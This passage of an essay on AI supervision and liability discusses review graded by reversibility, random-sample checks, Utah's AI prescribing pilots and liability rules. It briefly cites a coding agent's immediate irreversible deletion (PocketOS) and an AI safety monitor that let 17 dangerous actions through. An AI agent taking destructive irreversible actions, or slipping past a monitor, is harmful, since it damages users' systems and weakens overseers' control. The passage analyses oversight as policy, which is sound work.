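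| Serious, but able to wait or easy to limit, such as a deletion the host can reverse for 48 hours | The organisation delays it or caps the total, and assigns someone to check | Staff remove the limit, or nobody checks before the delay ends |
| Minor or easy to reverse, such as an edit to a file with a version history | The organisation checks a random sample and acts on the results | Nobody checks, or managers ignore what the checks find |

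Suppose a company's coding agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are serious and irreversible. If each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing those 100 would take 25 hours, while reviewing all the actions would take 25,000. Each reviewer would also see far fewer prompts, which might help them stay attentive.

The company should grade each action by its effect. The PocketOS deletion took effect immediately only because of the endpoint the agent used, so a rule that graded all deletions alike would have misclassified it. The company should treat an action as irreversible until it knows otherwise. Grading actions this way also gives companies a reason to make more of them reversible, because reversible actions need less supervision.

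A supervision duty should take into account who can reverse the harm. A bank can withdraw a loan refusal, but the applicant may be unable to reverse its effects, so an officer should approve the refusal first. That approval helps little if the officer cannot tell a wrongful refusal from a justified one. A duty graded only by stakes and reversibility may therefore require approval where it is least useful.

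### What random checks can find

For decisions that nobody examines individually, a random sample can show whether errors are common. If a share p of decisions is wrong and someone checks n of them at random, the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of decisions are wrong, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the organisation finds none, it can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%.

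Rare errors require many more checks. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the organisation needs about 3,000 checks for the same 95% chance of finding an error. In the earlier example of an AI monitor, 17 of the 99,517 actions it allowed were dangerous. By this formula, the company would need to check about 17,500 allowed actions to have the same chance of finding a dangerous one.

The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every error. If they recognise only one in ten, p falls from 1% to 0.1%, and 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding an error. If the checker finds no errors, the reason may then be that they cannot recognise them. An organisation should therefore also plant known errors in the sample.

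Sampling offers much less to a person wrongly refused by the bank. Suppose 10 of the bank's 2,400 monthly refusals are wrongful, and it checks 300 of the 2,400 at random. If the checkers recognise every wrongful refusal they see, the bank has about a 74% chance of finding at least one. But each of the ten applicants has only a one-in-eight chance that anyone will check her refusal, so on average the bank finds one or two of them and sends the rest their refusal letters.

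Finding an error in a sampled case can sometimes help other applicants too. If the error came from a fault that affects everyone with two employers, the bank can search for similar refusals and reopen them. A duty to sample should include this search, though it will not help applicants whose cases share no recognisable pattern or whose corrections come too late.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying a graded approach in medicine. Under a pilot that runs until October 2027, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review only a weekly sample.

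Approval beforehand and daily review can both count as real-time supervision. A doctor who finds an unsuitable cream the next day can tell the patient to stop using it, usually before it does much harm. Checking a weekly sample is closer to supervising the running system, since nobody would check most patients' prescriptions.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If they disagreed with 4%, a doctor would want to change about 20 of the 500 prescriptions in the second stage and could find them within a day. Suppose the system later treats 1,000 patients a week and a doctor checks 100 of them. The doctor would find about 4 of the 40 disputed prescriptions and miss the other 36. Some of those prescriptions may be reasonable, because doctors also disagree with each other.

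An earlier pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions and has measurable thresholds for reducing supervision. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the system in more than 98% of 250 cases, and then in more than 99% of 1,000, before they move to reviewing monthly random samples. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes the first threshold as 250 renewals for each class of drug and puts the later sample at about 10%.

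These thresholds make the duty definite, because the state can count how often doctors agree with the system. They are also reasonably strict. The first test allows at most four disagreements in 250, so a system whose renewals doctors would reject 3% of the time has only about a 13% chance of passing. Doctronic told the Deseret News (2026) that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time.

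But agreement is an imperfect measure of safety. If a doctor sees the system's recommendation before deciding and accepts a mistake, the mistake counts as an agreement. Reports of harm have the same weakness. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, no reported incident was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate" risk, but the assessment measured incidents against the supervising clinicians' own decisions.

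In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They worried that the system would renew prescriptions without the necessary clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It adds that the state received monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot. This answers the concern about the first phase, but it doesn't settle whether reviewing a random sample of renewals will be enough later.

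The state's role does not determine who pays for a mistake. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says that the state does not endorse Nolla's technology and that patients who suffer physical harm keep their legal remedies, except where the agreement waives or modifies the relevant law.

### Who takes the blame?

A supervision duty may protect a company better than it protects the public. When an automated system fails, the nearest employee takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company that chose it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this employee a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The usual example is the Tempe prosecution, in which only the safety driver faced criminal charges.

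Some employees risk blame whether they follow an algorithm or override it. Htin describes social workers who use algorithms to make decisions about child welfare. Critics say they ignored the data if they override the algorithm and a child dies, and that they enforced the bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

Blaming the last person involved can also hide a design fault. In April 2025 two men allegedly carried guns past the AI security scanners at Melbourne Cricket Ground. Early accounts suspected human error by the staff who searched people the scanners had flagged. Chiodo and colleagues point out that the scanners may have raised so many false alarms that the staff grew tired and stopped expecting to find anything, in which case replacing the staff would not have fixed the problem.

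Critics object that a duty nobody can perform only makes the operator a scapegoat. If no officer can recognise a certain kind of wrongful refusal, punishing one for missing it will not help the next officer find it. Officers may protect themselves by rejecting every doubtful case or by following the model, whichever is easier to defend.

Defenders of a duty that no supervisor can meet can reply that it still deters careless deployment, but this works only if the company pays for the harm. Suppose a system saves a company €2 million a year but causes €3 million of harm to others that no supervisor could prevent. A company that must pay for that harm has good reason to stop using the system. If the operator supervising the system takes the blame instead, the company keeps the €2 million and has little reason to change anything.

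Employers often have to pay for their employees' negligence. But if a court accepts that no officer could have caught the error, then no officer was negligent, and the claimant needs a case against the bank itself. The reply therefore supports a duty on the organisation, such as Green's, more than a duty on the person who signs.

According to Legal Theory Blog, Silva Urdaneta would have a court ask who controlled the conditions that mattered. Liability would not automatically pass to the deployer or provider when the operator lacks control. The bank would be the one in control if an officer missed an obvious error because the bank allowed 96 seconds per file, and the provider would be if it concealed that the model was unreliable for self-employed applicants.

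Sometimes a court cannot tell whose failure caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers had often breathed in asbestos at several workplaces, and doctors could not tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords held each employer liable in proportion to its contribution to the risk, so an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure paid 30% of the damages. Parliament soon made each employer liable for the full amount in mesothelioma cases, though courts could still use the earlier approach for AI. But they would need a way to measure each party's contribution, and AI errors have no obvious measure comparable to years of asbestos exposure.

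### Paying without proof of carelessness

Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide what supervision would have been adequate, because a company pays for the harm its system causes however careful it has been. In the earlier example, an AI monitor let through 17 dangerous actions, which caused an average of $1,000 of damage each. If the monitor was a reasonable precaution, the company might owe nothing in negligence. Under strict liability it would owe $17,000, so it would buy any further protection that saved more than it cost.

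Bathaee would reserve something like strict liability for black boxes that operate with little supervision and could do grave damage. Htin prefers negligence, arguing that strict liability would discourage innovation, could make open-source developers pay for other people's misuse, and fits poorly with systems that change after release. Htin also notes that courts have often begun with strict liability for a new technology and moved to negligence once they understood its risks. That history arguably supports strict liability for opaque systems now, at least where nobody yet knows how often they fail.

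The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes this approach to defective products, including software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Opacity could make this proof impossible. Htin explains that if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to show how an AI system caused harm, the court must presume that it did, and the developer can rebut this with evidence such as logs.

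A claimant cannot win by showing only that the system is opaque, because the directive also requires her to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. A patient might do this by showing that the system recommended a drug that her record lists as an allergy. The developer would then have to produce evidence that the product was not defective or did not cause her reaction. This gives developers a reason to keep good records, even though no rule specifies how they must supervise each decision.

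The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It covers neither the loss of a company's database nor purely financial losses, such as those from a refused loan. Even a broader strict liability rule would not help many wrongly refused applicants, because they could not prove that the refusal was wrong.

### Forbidding what nobody can supervise

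Lawmakers could instead forbid organisations from using systems whose dangerous errors nobody can catch. Manheim and Homewood want organisations to ask whether meaningful supervision is possible in a particular setting before relying on it. They cite Mitchell and colleagues (2025), who argue that nobody should build fully autonomous general systems. Gaube and colleagues leave open what the law should do where meaningful oversight is not possible.

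A ban on opaque systems would be easy to enforce because a court would only have to establish that a company used one, not assess how well anyone supervised it. But some systems that nobody can check case by case are better than the alternative. Suppose doctors find 800 of every 1,000 tumours, while an AI tool finds 900 but gives no usable reason when it reports a clear scan. Banning the tool because doctors cannot verify those reports would leave another 100 tumours undetected.

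The hospital can justify using such a tool because it can measure the tool's performance by following patients for several years and counting the tumours that the tool missed. The case for a ban is much stronger if the errors are serious and irreversible, supervisors cannot recognise them in time, and nobody can find out afterwards how often they happen. The organisation then has no evidence that the system is better than the people or simpler software it replaces.

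Loan models come close to meeting these conditions, but a bank can estimate how often its model is wrong by lending to a random sample of people the model would refuse. A regulator could forbid banks from using an opaque model unless they run such a test or show that a readable points table would perform clearly worse. This would prevent banks from exposing applicants to errors they had never tried to measure, though some applicants would still be wrongly refused.

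A prohibition can also apply to particular decisions instead of the whole system. Doctronic's system may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment plan or start a new prescription, and it must pass complex cases to a doctor. Nolla's system can start prescriptions, but only for topical acne treatments it selects from preapproved options, and not for severe acne.
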